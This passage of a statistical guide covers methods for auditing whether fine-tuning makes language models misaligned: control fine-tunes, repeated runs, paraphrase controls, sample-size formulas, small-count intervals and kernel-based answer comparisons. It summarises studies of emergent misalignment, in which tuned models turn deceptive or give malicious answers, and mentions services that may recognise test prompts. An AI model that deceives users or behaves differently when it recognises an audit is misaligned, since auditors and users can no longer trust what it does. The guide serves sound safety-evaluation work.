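Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, used this control on a large scale. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, and trained a harmless counterpart for each of the 104 combinations. For each of eight bad behaviors, such as deception, they measured how often it occurred before fine-tuning, $r$, and after it, $r'$, and computed

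$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now misbehaves every time. The harmful fine-tunes averaged 0.233 across the behaviors and the harmless ones averaged −0.023, so most of the effect came from the content of the answers.

Harmless training made deception less common, giving the harmless copies a deception score of −0.114 relative to their base models. The harmful fine-tunes scored 0.429 against their base models and 0.543 against the harmless copies. In this case, comparing only with the base models would have understated the effect of the harmful answers.

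One harmless copy, Ministral 3 14B fine-tuned on secure code, scored 0.275, higher than the average for harmful data. No other harmless copy scored above 0.090. Secure code was the only harmless dataset that didn't reuse the prompts of its harmful counterpart, so Domingues and colleagues suspect that part of this model's apparent misalignment comes from training on code in general. If an auditor compared a model tuned on insecure code with its base but not with a copy tuned on secure code, they could easily blame the security flaws for such a change.

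The answers in the two datasets should match in length as well as in subject. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice until it became misaligned, then on safe advice. The misalignment nearly vanished after about 40 safe examples, and a second round of risky advice didn't bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they used answers of similar length, the rapid repair largely disappeared, and risky advice could make the model misaligned again.

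*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) argues that training on aligned answers can cause misalignment. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on two popular instruction datasets with safety-related questions removed, and in every case the tuned models complied with many more unsafe requests. To find out whether the training process itself was responsible, they had one of the base models answer the same questions and then fine-tuned it on its own answers. The increase in harmful compliance was far smaller. A model tuned on its own answers is therefore a useful extra control, because it shows roughly what the training process does when the model has nothing new to learn.

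All of these controls require the training recipe, and the closest match also requires the training prompts. An outside auditor who has only the finished model can fine-tune the base model on public data in a similar format, but that comparison will be looser.

### Repeating the fine-tuning

A harmless copy is still the product of one training run, and so is the suspect model. If the auditor wants to know what a training set does, drawing more answers from one tuned model soon stops helping. Suppose the true misalignment rate varies between training runs with a standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{run}}$, and that the average rate over all possible runs is $r$. With $s$ training runs and $n$ answers from each, the standard error of the estimated average is about

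$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{s} + \frac{r(1-r)}{sn}}$$

More answers shrink only the second term. If the average rate is 7% and runs vary by 2 percentage points, the errors are:

| Training runs | Answers per run | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2.1 points |
| 1 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 2.0 points |
| 5 | 400 | 2,000 | 1.1 points |
| 10 | 200 | 2,000 | 0.9 points |

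Collecting a hundred times as many answers from one model barely improves the estimate, while spreading the original 2,000 answers over five models nearly halves the error. However, training five models costs more than training one.

Label shuffling leads to the same conclusion. To test the effect of the training data, the auditor has to shuffle the labels of whole training runs, because all the answers from one run share whatever luck that run had. With one harmful and one harmless run, there are only two arrangements, so even a one-sided p-value can't be lower than 0.5. Three runs of each kind give 20 arrangements and a smallest two-sided p-value of 0.10. Four of each give 70 arrangements and a smallest p-value of 0.029, so four is the minimum for a significant result at the 5% level with this test. (Tests that assume a bell-shaped distribution can manage with fewer runs, but with three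 or four runs there is no good way to check that assumption.)

Fraser and colleagues trained five versions of each model and tested them at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. For the Llama models, the average harmfulness score was always higher at 0.7, but the ranges of the individual versions' scores overlapped so much that a researcher with only one version might have concluded the opposite.

*ContextLift* (2026) separates the two kinds of variation by drawing 1,200 answers (50 to each of 24 prompts) for every training seed and every version of the training method. This many answers gives a fairly precise estimate of each model's rate, so the spread between seeds shows how much the training runs differ.

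Domingues and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of base model and dataset, and they acknowledge that their confidence intervals leave out variation between training runs. The interval for one model's average score runs from 0.213 to 0.225. Their harmless fine-tunes had a standard deviation of 0.063, which is much larger than the width of that interval, although it also includes differences between models and datasets. The large gap between harmful and harmless training is convincing because it holds on average over 104 pairs, but small differences in their ranking of models are much less reliable.

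### Changing the wording and length of the prompts

Even when both models get the same prompts, the prompts' wording and length affect how large a real difference looks. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* investigates why researchers disagree about whether mixing benign data into harmful training data prevents emergent misalignment. In tests on two sizes of Qwen 2.5, no single property of the benign data explained the disagreement. Much of it came from the test questions. The standard benchmark uses short questions, and lengthening them substantially changed the measured misalignment in both models. An audit with only short prompts could therefore give a poor estimate of how the model behaves with users who write long ones.

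Some tests for bias change one detail of a prompt, such as a patient's gender, and check whether the answer changes. Sampling noise alone is a poor baseline for these tests, because unrelated edits can also change the answer. In *Compared to What?* (2026), Yang, Levy and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they instead paraphrased a sentence and left the gender alone, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time. The two rates are statistically indistinguishable, so most of the apparent sensitivity to gender may be sensitivity to any change in the text.

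Their method gives every edited prompt a paraphrase as its control. Because larger edits change more answers, they first measure what share of the tokens the edit changed, then have a language model paraphrase the original prompt while changing about the same share. In one of their tests, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens altered 6% of the answers, and paraphrases that changed 60% altered 14%. For each prompt $i$, they then compute

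$$\Delta_i = d(p_i, p_i') - d(p_i, p_i'')$$

where $p_i$ is the original prompt, $p_i'$ the edited one, $p_i''$ the paraphrase, and $d$ measures how far apart the model's answer probabilities are on two prompts. If the average of $\Delta_i$ is significantly above zero, the edit matters more than an ordinary rewording.

Yang and colleagues applied this paraphrase control to an earlier study of medical triage, which had reported that models were sensitive to the patient's gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant after correction, all for one model and one kind of edit, which added expressive language such as exclamations. They also compared the edits with sampling noise by giving the model the unchanged prompt 10 times. An audit that controlled only for sampling noise would have reported an effect in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but in 12 of those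 14 the effect was no larger than that of a paraphrase.

The method can still detect strong effects. Swapping the patient's gender changed the two models' answers about whether the patient was male 87% and 96% of the time. The method also detected a small but clear gender bias in a larger test with 4,472 professional biographies. But the triage study had only 100 patient descriptions, so it could have missed modest effects. And if some paraphrases accidentally changed the meaning, the control was too strict.

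Comparing a base model with a tuned one needs a different version of this control, since the prompt stays the same and the model changes. The auditor can write several paraphrases of each prompt, some longer, and measure the gap between the models on each. If a gap appears with only one of five wordings but persists when many answers are sampled, it is probably real but narrow. The same data show how much rewording alone changes the base model's behavior. If paraphrasing a question moves the base model's misalignment rate from 5% to 9%, a four-point rise after fine-tuning is no larger than the effect of rewording. The rise may still matter, especially if it occurs across the whole prompt bank, where the effects of individual wordings tend to average out.

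## How many prompts and how many samples per prompt

Paraphrases, controls and repeated training runs all use up answers, and the auditor can collect only a limited number. In the invented audit, each model gives 2,000 answers, 10 to each of 200 prompts. The auditor could instead collect one answer to each of 2,000 prompts, or 100 answers to each of 20. The best split depends on whether the claim is about the average shift or about a single prompt.

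### The variance of the average shift

Let $b_i$ and $t_i$ be the true misalignment rates of the base and tuned models on prompt $i$, meaning the rates the auditor would find with unlimited answers. The true shift on that prompt is $d_i = t_i - b_i$. With $n$ answers from each model, the auditor observes a shift $D_i$, which varies around $d_i$ with variance

$$\frac{b_i(1-b_i) + t_i(1-t_i)}{n}$$

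This is because a yes-or-no outcome with rate $r$ has variance $r(1-r)$, averaging $n$ answers divides the variance by $n$, and the variances of two independent averages add up. The true shifts also differ from prompt to prompt, which adds a second source of variation. If the auditor draws $m$ prompts independently, the average observed shift has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar D) = \frac{\tau^2}{m} + \frac{v_b + v_t}{mn}$$

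where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true shifts across prompts, and $v_b$ and $v_t$ are the averages of $b_i(1-b_i)$ and $t_i(1-t_i)$. The standard error is the square root of this. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, uses the same decomposition to plan comparisons of two models on a benchmark.

Suppose the base model misbehaves in 5% of its answers to every prompt, and fine-tuning raises the rate to 55% on 4% of prompts (about eight in a bank of 200) without changing the rest. The average shift is 2 percentage points. The true shifts have a variance of about 0.01 (a standard deviation of about 10 points), and the two sampling variances add up to about 0.10.

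| Prompts | Answers per prompt from each model | Total answers per model | Standard error | Average shift detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 2.3 points | 6.6 points |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 1.0 points | 2.8 points |
| 200 | 100 | 20,000 | 0.74 points | 2.1 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.74 points | 2.1 points |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 2.3 points | 6.6 points |

(The last column is 2.8 standard errors, for a two-sided test at the 5% level.)

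With the same 200 prompts, going from one answer per prompt to 10 more than halves the error. Going from 10 to 100 helps much less, because the error can't fall below 0.71 points however many answers the auditor draws. One answer to each of 2,000 prompts is as precise as 100 answers to each of 200, with a tenth as many answers in total. 100 answers to each of 20 prompts are no more precise than one answer to each of 200.

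The 20-prompt design has a large standard error, but a worse problem is that it can miss the affected prompts entirely. If fine-tuning affects 4% of prompts, there is a 44% chance that a bank of 20 contains none of them. The auditor would then see almost no shift on any prompt and estimate a small error, and so couldn't tell from the data that the bank had missed the affected prompts.

Turning the formula around gives the number of prompts needed to detect an average shift $\delta$:

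$$m = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\left(\tau^2 + \frac{v_b+v_t}{n}\right)}{\delta^2}$$

To detect the 2-point shift with 80% power, the auditor needs about 2,160 prompts with one answer each, 390 with 10 answers each, or 220 with 100 answers each. The hypothetical audit, with 200 prompts and 10 answers each, would detect the shift only about half the time.

### How many answers per prompt

Miller advises drawing enough answers per question that the sampling variance, $(v_b+v_t)/n$ here, is small compared with the variance between questions. With 0.10 and 0.01, that means well over 10 answers. This is good advice for someone with a fixed benchmark, who can't get more questions. An auditor who can add prompts should usually do that first. If a new prompt costs $c_p$ to write and check, and one more pair of answers costs $c_a$, the most precise design for a given budget has

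$$n = \sqrt{\frac{v_b+v_t}{\tau^2}\cdot\frac{c_p}{c_a}}$$

answers per prompt. If a prompt costs as much as 10 pairs of answers, this gives $n=10$. If it costs the same as one pair, it gives about three. An auditor with a large supply of real user prompts, which cost almost nothing, should draw one answer to each, at least for estimating the average.

The ratio of the two variances differs a lot between comparisons. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, which comes from sampling answers, for many pairs of models. Prediction noise was usually larger. For two training runs that started from the same checkpoint and took the same programming benchmark, its standard error was about six times that of data noise, so its variance was about 36 times as large. Repeated answers help a lot in a case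 like that. A base model and its tuned version are also closely related, but emergent misalignment tends to affect a few prompts strongly, which makes $\tau^2$ larger and the ratio smaller.

A pilot run with several answers per prompt can settle the matter. The auditor computes the variance of the observed shifts across prompts, $s_D^2$, and subtracts the part due to sampling:

$$\hat\tau^2 = s_D^2 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_i \frac{\hat b_i(1-\hat b_i)+\hat t_i(1-\hat t_i)}{n-1}$$

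Here $\hat b_i$ and $\hat t_i$ are the observed rates. A small pilot can give a negative estimate. The true variance is then probably small, but the pilot can't show how small.

Lowering the temperature reduces the sampling variance without requiring more answers per question, but it can increase the variance between questions, which more answers can't reduce. Miller gives an example in which the probability of a correct answer to a true/false question is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. At $T=0$ every question scores exactly 0 or 1, so the sampling variance disappears, but the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. If a single token decides the score, as in a multiple-choice test, Miller recommends reading the token's probability directly. This removes the sampling variance without changing the model's behavior, but it doesn't work for open-ended answers.

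### Giving both models the same prompts

The variance formula assumes a paired comparison, in which both models answer the same prompts and the auditor analyzes the difference on each one. If each model got its own random set of prompts, one set might happen to contain more provocative questions. The first term would then be the variance of the base model's rates plus the variance of the tuned model's rates, instead of the variance of the shifts. For the same number of prompts, pairing reduces the variance of the result by

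$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(b_i,t_i)}{m}$$

Suppose the base model's rate averages 8% across prompts with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the shifts have a standard deviation of 10 points and are unrelated to the base model's rate. With 200 prompts and 10 answers per prompt, the standard error is about 1.0 points with pairing and 1.8 without. The unpaired audit would need about three times as many prompts to be equally precise.

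HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems. Wang calculates that two models scoring around 50% on it must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant if each model gives one answer per problem and the analysis doesn't pair their results by problem. Either pairing the results or averaging over many answers per problem lowers this threshold to 8 points. Doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points, because each method removes a different part of the noise.

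Pairing helps less when the models have less in common. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six small models on 1,497 exam questions. Pairing cut the standard error of a difference from about 1.6 points to 1.3, but the number of nominally significant differences between models stayed at five out of 15. Still, pairing requires nothing extra, and an auditor comparing a model with its fine-tuned version has good reason to use it.

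### Prompts that resemble each other

The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent. Five paraphrases of one question are not, because a question that brings out a change in one wording will often do so in another. If each question has $k$ wordings and the observed shifts on two wordings of the same question have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of

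$$1 + (k-1)\rho$$

Suppose the 200 prompts in the invented audit are 40 questions in five wordings each, with a correlation of 0.5 between results for wordings of the same question. The variance triples, and the standard error rises from 1.0 to 1.7 points. The 200 prompts then give about the same precision as 67 independent ones.

Factors of this size occur in practice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) tested fine-tuned models on 30 questions about self-interest, each in six paraphrases. Correlation among the paraphrases multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. Miller found a larger effect on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error was 0.44 when the questions were treated as independent and 1.34 after allowing for the shared passages. On another reading test the correction was only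 10%, so the auditor has to estimate the factor from the data.

Repeated answers to one prompt form a group in the same way. An auditor who puts all 2,000 answers from each model into a standard test for two proportions treats them as independent observations, but they are 10 answers to each of 200 prompts. The simplest remedy is to compute one shift per question, averaging over all its wordings and answers. The standard deviation of those shifts, divided by the square root of the number of questions, is a standard error that includes every source of noise below the level of the question. Kaplan accounts for the same noise by resampling whole questions with replacement 10,000 times and recomputing the result each time. *evalci* (2026) is a Python library that uses decades-old methods to handle paired data with repeated answers.

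Statistical models with random effects can do the same job, but they are easy to misspecify. Mandujano Reyes first fitted one that grouped the exam questions by subject but had no term for the individual question, and it lost nearly all the benefit of pairing. Adding a term for each question within its subject restored that benefit.

None of these methods works well with very few groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations in which the usual 95% intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time in small data sets, even with Miller's correction for grouped questions. Those intervals rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies treating the average of a large sample as if it followed a bell curve. The count that matters is the number of independent prompts, so even an audit with 2,000 answers can have this problem.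 Bowyer and colleagues recommend other methods below a few hundred data points, so a bank of 200 prompts is near the borderline.

### When the prompts are a fixed set

Sometimes the auditor cares only about the prompts in the bank. Wang gives the example of a driving test whose questions are all published. A company might similarly have a list of 50 questions that its support chatbot must never get wrong. The choice of prompts then involves no chance, the first term of the variance formula drops out, and the standard error is

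$$\sqrt{\frac{v_b+v_t}{mn}}$$

For the invented audit, this error is 0.71 points instead of 1.0. It is also the right error for testing whether fine-tuning changed anything on these prompts, because if nothing changed, every true shift is zero and so is $\tau^2$. Shuffling labels within each prompt tests the same hypothesis.

The two errors can differ greatly when there are few prompts. With eight questions and 100 answers to each, the invented variances give a standard error of 1.1 points for those eight questions but 3.7 for prompts in general. The auditor also needs a larger multiplier for prompts in general (2.36 instead of 1.96), because the spread is estimated from only eight shifts. The 95% interval is therefore about ±9 points for prompts in general, compared with ±2 for those eight questions.

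Schreiber and Goldstein put the eight selected questions from the original emergent-misalignment study to two versions of GPT-4o, one tuned on insecure code and one on secure code, and collected about 800 answers from each model. The insecure-code model had lower alignment scores on every question, but the gap ranged from 2.1 points out of 100, on a question where a user complained about her husband, to 32.1, on "What is your wish?" The average gap over all answers was 11.7 points. The 95% interval is roughly 10 to 13 if the answers are treated as independent, but about 3 to 23 if the eight questions are treated as the independent units.

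They also tried the 48 questions that the original researchers had fixed in advance, and the gap was 6.5 points, which is well outside the narrow interval but inside the wide one. Even the wide interval isn't strictly valid, because it assumes the eight questions were drawn at random. The original researchers chose them for their interesting answers, and a standard error can't correct for that selection.

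### What emergent-misalignment studies have done

The *Peer Review File* shows that a referee raised this problem when Betley and colleagues submitted their study to *Nature*. The referee called 8 plus 48 questions a small dataset and asked for more prompts because misalignment was so much lower on the questions fixed in advance. The referee also wanted a table of exact sample sizes and confidence intervals. The researchers replied that their main contribution was to show that the phenomenon exists, and that its exact size matters less because it varies with the model and the prompt. They also pointed to increases on two larger benchmarks.

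The reply is reasonable for claims that an effect exists. If a model tuned on insecure code gives malicious answers to one unrelated question far more often than its control does, then the effect of the tuning has spread beyond code, and sampling many answers to a few questions is a good way to show this. The same data are much weaker evidence that one model is more misaligned than another, or that a training method halves the effect. Kaplan argues that an eight-question test has only eight independent units, and that its results for one model and one change are mostly too imprecise to use. That is right for claims about prompts in general but too harsh for claims about those eight questions.

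Schreiber and Goldstein designed their own benchmark to be broader. It has 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the model would do if someone betrayed its trust, spread evenly over eight categories. They drew three completions of each at a temperature of 1, or 720 per model. Applying the invented variances of 0.01 and 0.10 to this design and three others shows how much the number of prompts matters:

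| Design | Prompts | Answers per prompt | Standard error, these prompts only | Standard error, prompts in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The eight selected questions | 8 | about 100 | 1.1 points | 3.7 points |
| *ContextLift* | 24 | 50 | 0.9 points | 2.2 points |
| *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* | 168 | 8 | 0.9 points | 1.2 points |
| The 240-sentence benchmark | 240 | 3 | 1.2 points | 1.3 points |

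These figures compare only the designs, since each study has its own variances and scoring method. The 240-sentence benchmark uses fewer answers than the eight-question test and is almost three times as precise for prompts in general. Its real advantage is probably smaller, because many of its prompts are variations of the same sentence and are likely to shift together. Schreiber and Goldstein wrote five to eight starting sentences per category, had a language model produce variations, and kept 30 per category, so the 240 prompts come from only 40 to 64 starting sentences.

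The main test compared the average scores of the two models' completions without matching them by prompt. Ignoring the pairing makes such a test less sensitive, but ignoring the similarity between completions of related prompts makes it understate the uncertainty. These errors work in opposite directions, and the published averages aren't enough to tell which is larger.

### Testing one prompt at a time

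For a single prompt there is no variation between prompts to worry about, only sampling noise. The number of answers needed from each model to tell a rate $b$ from a rate $t$ is about

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,[\,b(1-b)+t(1-t)\,]}{(t-b)^2}$$

At 80% power, this gives:

| Base model | Tuned model | Answers from each model, threshold 0.05 | Answers from each model, threshold 0.00025 |
|---|---|---|---|
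| 0.1% | 1% | 1,100 | 2,700 |
| 1% | 5% | 280 | 730 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 | 1,100 |
| 5% | 20% | 70 | 190 |

The stricter threshold corrects for testing 200 prompts. Testing all 200 for a change from 1% to 5% would take 730 answers per prompt from each model, or 292,000 answers in total.

The formula relies on the bell curve, which is a poor approximation for small counts. Fisher's exact test avoids it. If the two models give $K$ misaligned answers in total, a random shuffle of the labels assigns $k$ of them to the tuned model with probability

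$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{n}{k}\binom{n}{K-k}}{\binom{2n}{K}}$$

and the p-value is the sum of the probabilities of all divisions that are no more likely than the observed one. Its caution has a price. Telling 1% from 5% takes roughly 330 answers per model with Fisher's test instead of 280.

With few answers per prompt, even the most extreme result may not pass the corrected threshold of 0.00025. If the base model gives 0 misaligned answers out of 5 and the tuned model gives 5 out of 5, Fisher's p-value is $2/\binom{10}{5}$, or 0.008. That is significant for a prompt chosen in advance, but an audit that draws five answers per prompt from each model and applies this correction can't flag any single prompt. A perfect split gives 0.002 with six answers from each model, 0.0006 with seven and 0.00016 with eight, so at least eight are needed to pass the threshold.

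The invented audit, with 10 answers per prompt, does only slightly better. If the base model gives no misaligned answers to a prompt, the tuned model has to give at least nine for the audit to flag it. Even if fine-tuning had raised the rate of misaligned answers on one prompt from 5% to 85%, the audit would flag that prompt only about 39% of the time.

Fisher's test is also stricter than its stated threshold when the behavior is uncommon. If both models misbehave 5% of the time, a threshold of 0.05 nominally allows false positives on up to one prompt in 20. But with 10 answers per model, a difference is significant only if the split is at least as extreme as 0 against 5, which happens by chance on about one prompt in 13,000. An auditor who finds no significant prompts has learned little, because the test was unlikely to detect a moderate change.

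### Behavior that rarely appears

If a behavior never appears in $n$ independent answers, the largest rate that would still give this result 5% of the time is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

At 95% confidence, seeing a behavior in zero out of 100 answers still allows a true rate as high as about 3%, and zero out of 10 allows 26%. For the same reason, it takes about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing a behavior that occurs once in 1,000 answers.

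Seeing a behavior once takes far fewer answers than showing that fine-tuning caused it. Suppose the base model never shows the behavior and the tuned model shows it at a rate of 1 in 1,000 answers. With equal numbers of answers from each model, the tuned model must show it at least six times for Fisher's test to give p < 0.05. To have an 80% chance of seeing it six times, the auditor needs about 8,000 answers from each model. The comparison is harder still if the base model sometimes shows the behavior too. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from 0.9%, both typical of emergent misalignment in small open models, takes about 4,000 independent answers per model.

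Independence matters for the $3/n$ rule too. If none of the 2,000 answers in the invented audit is misaligned, the rule gives an upper limit of 0.15%. But suppose the tuned model always misbehaves on one prompt in 100 and never on the rest, for an average rate of 1%. A random bank of 200 prompts has a 13% chance of containing no such prompt, whether the auditor draws 10 answers to each or 1,000. With 20 prompts, the auditor would miss the behavior 82% of the time. For behavior that depends on the prompt, the auditor should use the number of prompts as $n$. With 200 prompts, this gives an upper limit of 1.5% of prompts instead of 0.15% of answers.

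### Intervals for small counts

The textbook 95% interval for a rate is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It fails badly for small counts. If a model gives no misaligned answers, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, as if the auditor were certain. Bowyer and colleagues found that even with 100 data points, the nominal 95% interval was too narrow on average and contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Resampling the data (the bootstrap) did no better.

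Three alternatives are easy to compute. The Clopper–Pearson interval contains every rate that an exact test would not reject, and it is wider than necessary. The Wilson interval inverts an approximate test instead. The Bayesian interval starts from the assumption that all rates are equally likely, and after $k$ misaligned answers out of $n$, the probability distribution for the true rate is

$$\mathrm{Beta}(1+k,\;1+n-k)$$

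The middle 95% of this distribution is the interval.

| Misaligned answers | Textbook | Clopper–Pearson | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 31% | 0% to 28% | 0.2% to 28% |
| 1 of 10 | −9% to 29% | 0.3% to 45% | 1.8% to 40% | 2.3% to 41% |
| 0 of 100 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.6% | 0% to 3.7% | 0.03% to 3.6% |
| 3 of 100 | −0.3% to 6.3% | 0.6% to 8.5% | 1.0% to 8.5% | 1.1% to 8.4% |

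(The upper limits for zero counts are slightly higher than the $3/n$ rule gives, because a two-sided 95% interval leaves only 2.5% on each side.)

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or the Bayesian interval. For an audit, it hardly matters which is used, and both are far better than the textbook formula. Both assume that answers are independent and share the same rate, so they suit repeated answers to one prompt. For the whole prompt bank, an interval based on one shift per prompt is safer.

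The Bayesian method extends easily to comparing two models, but the result needs careful interpretation. If the base model gives 0 misaligned answers out of 10 and the tuned model gives 3 out of 10, the method gives a 95.5% probability that the tuned model has the higher true rate, while Fisher's p-value is 0.21. The Bayesian figure looks stronger partly because the method assumes from the start that the two rates are unrelated and almost certainly different. That is a bad assumption for a base model and its fine-tuned version, which behave nearly the same on most prompts. The method also ignores how the auditor came to look at this prompt among 200.

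### Screening first, then resampling

An auditor who wants to find the affected prompts, and not just the average shift, can first draw a few answers to every prompt, then draw many more to the prompts that seem most likely to be affected. This avoids having to draw hundreds of answers to every prompt.

In the invented audit, fine-tuning raised the rate of misaligned answers from 5% to 55% on eight of the 200 prompts. The auditor first draws 10 answers per prompt from each model and selects every prompt on which the tuned model gives at least three more misaligned answers than the base model. On average, this selects about 7.4 of the eight affected prompts, plus one or two others by chance. The auditor then draws 100 new answers from each model for each of the nine or so selected prompts. The two stages take about 5,800 answers in total, whereas drawing 100 answers per prompt from both models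 for all 200 prompts would take 40,000.

The second-stage test must use only the new answers. The first-stage counts are high partly because the auditor selected prompts with high counts, so including them would exaggerate the shifts. Kaplan saw what looks like the same effect when choosing which traits to test. In a preliminary run with few questions, fine-tuning on harmful medical advice lowered the rate of aligned answers about self-interest by about 18 points. Kaplan chose that trait for further study because the shift was large, and the drop was 12 points on newly written questions. The first estimate had an interval from about 7 to 30 points, so some of the difference between the two estimates may be ordinary noise. Using only new answers also means that the correction for multiple tests has to cover just the nine selected prompts, not all 200.

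Screening works less well for smaller changes. A cutoff of three misses most increases from 5% to 20%. Lowering the cutoff to two catches 48% of them, but also lets through about 11 unaffected prompts instead of one or two. Resampling those extra prompts takes around 2,000 answers, which is worthwhile if the auditor cares about moderate changes. No cutoff helps with a behavior that appears once in 1,000 answers to a given prompt, because 99% of the time it won't appear in any of the 10 answers.

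## Turning open-ended answers into testable scores

The sample-size formulas assume that every answer is already labeled as misaligned or not. A model's answers are open-ended text, so the auditor needs a rule for turning them into numbers before running a test. A program can count something simple, such as words or refusals, which supports a narrow claim like "the tuned model's answers are shorter". A distance measure can compare the two sets of answers as a whole, which supports only the claim that they differ somehow. Or a judge can label whether each answer shows a named trait, which supports the kind of claim auditors usually want, but the results then include the judge's errors.

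### Features a program can count

A counting rule takes almost no compute, gives the same result every time, and can be inspected. Length is a single number for each answer, so the auditor can average it within each prompt and use the same paired standard errors as for a misalignment rate.

Counting rules still misclassify some answers. A refusal counter that searches for "I can't help" will miss "That's not something I'd do". If fine-tuning led the model to use the second phrase instead of the first, the count would fall even though the model refused just as often. Reading a few dozen answers from each model usually exposes this kind of error.

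Programs can also score tests of ability. These scores help to interpret other results, because a confused model can give harmful advice by mistake. Domingues and colleagues ran science questions, math problems and instruction-following tasks alongside their misalignment tests, and flagged any model whose ability score fell by more than 5 percentage points while its misalignment rose. Ministral 3 14B lost 6.7 points and had the largest rise in misalignment of their eight models, so part of that rise may be due to lost ability. Gemma 3 4B lost almost as much ability but had a much smaller rise in misalignment, so lost ability can't be the whole explanation.

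Few harmful traits have a reliable counting rule, though. No list of keywords picks out reckless financial advice.

### Comparing whole answers with a kernel

A kernel is a function $k(y,y')$ that scores how similar two answers are. Let $B$ and $B'$ be two independent answers from the base model to one prompt, and $T$ and $T'$ two from the tuned model. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is

$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(B,B')] + \mathbb{E}[k(T,T')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(B,T)]$$

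The first two terms measure how similar each model's answers are to one another, and the last measures how similar the two models' answers are to each other. The MMD is zero if the models answer alike, because all three averages are then equal, and positive if they differ in a way the kernel detects. With 10 answers from each model, the auditor estimates the terms from 45 pairs of base answers, 45 pairs of tuned answers and 100 mixed pairs, then averages the result over prompts.

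Suppose the kernel is 1 when two answers have the same misalignment mark and 0 otherwise. If the misalignment rates are $b$ and $t$, the formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{MMD} = 2(b-t)^2$$

so comparing misalignment rates is a special case of comparing answers with a kernel. A richer kernel can pick up changes that the mark ignores. To get a p-value, the auditor shuffles the labels within each prompt and recomputes the MMD many times.

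Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied this test to language models to check whether companies that serve an open model run the published version. A kernel that checks whether two answers are identical can in principle detect any difference, but long answers almost never repeat, so a small sample contains almost no matches. Gao et al. got better results with a cruder kernel, based on the Hamming distance, that counts the positions at which two answers have the same token.

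The main test used 25 snippets of Wikipedia text, which the models continued for up to 50 tokens at a temperature of 1. With 10 answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized or watermarked models (watermarking adds a hidden statistical signature to a model's text). When both sets of answers came from the same model, the test reported a difference in 4% to 7% of trials, close to the intended 5%. Power varied a lot between cases. The test detected a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B every time, but an 8-bit version only 8% of the time, barely more than the false positive rate. In an audit of 31 commercial services, 11 failed.

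The Hamming kernel compares answers word by word at each position and ignores how words combine. Suppose the base model answers "take aspirin" and "avoid bleach" each half the time, and the tuned model answers "take bleach" and "avoid aspirin" each half the time. Any base answer matches any tuned answer in one position, and two answers from the same model also match in one position on average, so the MMD is zero. Real answers are unlikely to cancel out this exactly, but a finding of no difference always depends on the kernel.

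*Model Equality Testing* needs several answers per prompt from each model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test for auditing companies that might recognize test prompts or swap in another model only some of the time. As Karvonen and colleagues describe it, the auditor draws one answer from the model under test and about 100 from a trusted reference model, then scores each answer by how highly the reference model ranks its tokens. If the two models are the same, the single answer's score is equally likely to fall at any rank among the others. The test suits an audit with many prompts and one answer per prompt from the tuned model, but the auditor needs the reference model's token probabilities.

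### Comparing meanings

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) compares the meanings of answers instead of their tokens. In the paper's example, "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" give the same advice but have different tokens at every position. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, and the cosine of the angle between two lists measures how similar the answers are.

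The method draws $k$ answers from each model. It collects the similarities between pairs of base answers, $P_0$, which show how much the base model varies, and the similarities between base and tuned answers, $P_1$. The effect size $\omega$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two collections, which is zero when their distributions are the same. For the p-value, Rauba and colleagues shuffle the answers and recompute the similarities and $\omega$. Shuffling the similarities directly would be wrong because similarities that share an answer are correlated.

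They mostly used the method to compare prompts. They gave GPT-4 a health question, with or without an instruction to play a role. The answers didn't change significantly when it played any of the four medical roles (effect sizes of 0.20 to 0.25) or a child (0.27). The answers did change significantly when it played a conference reviewer (0.28) or a comedian (0.32). An effect size of 0.2 can therefore mean no change, so it can't be interpreted without its p-value.

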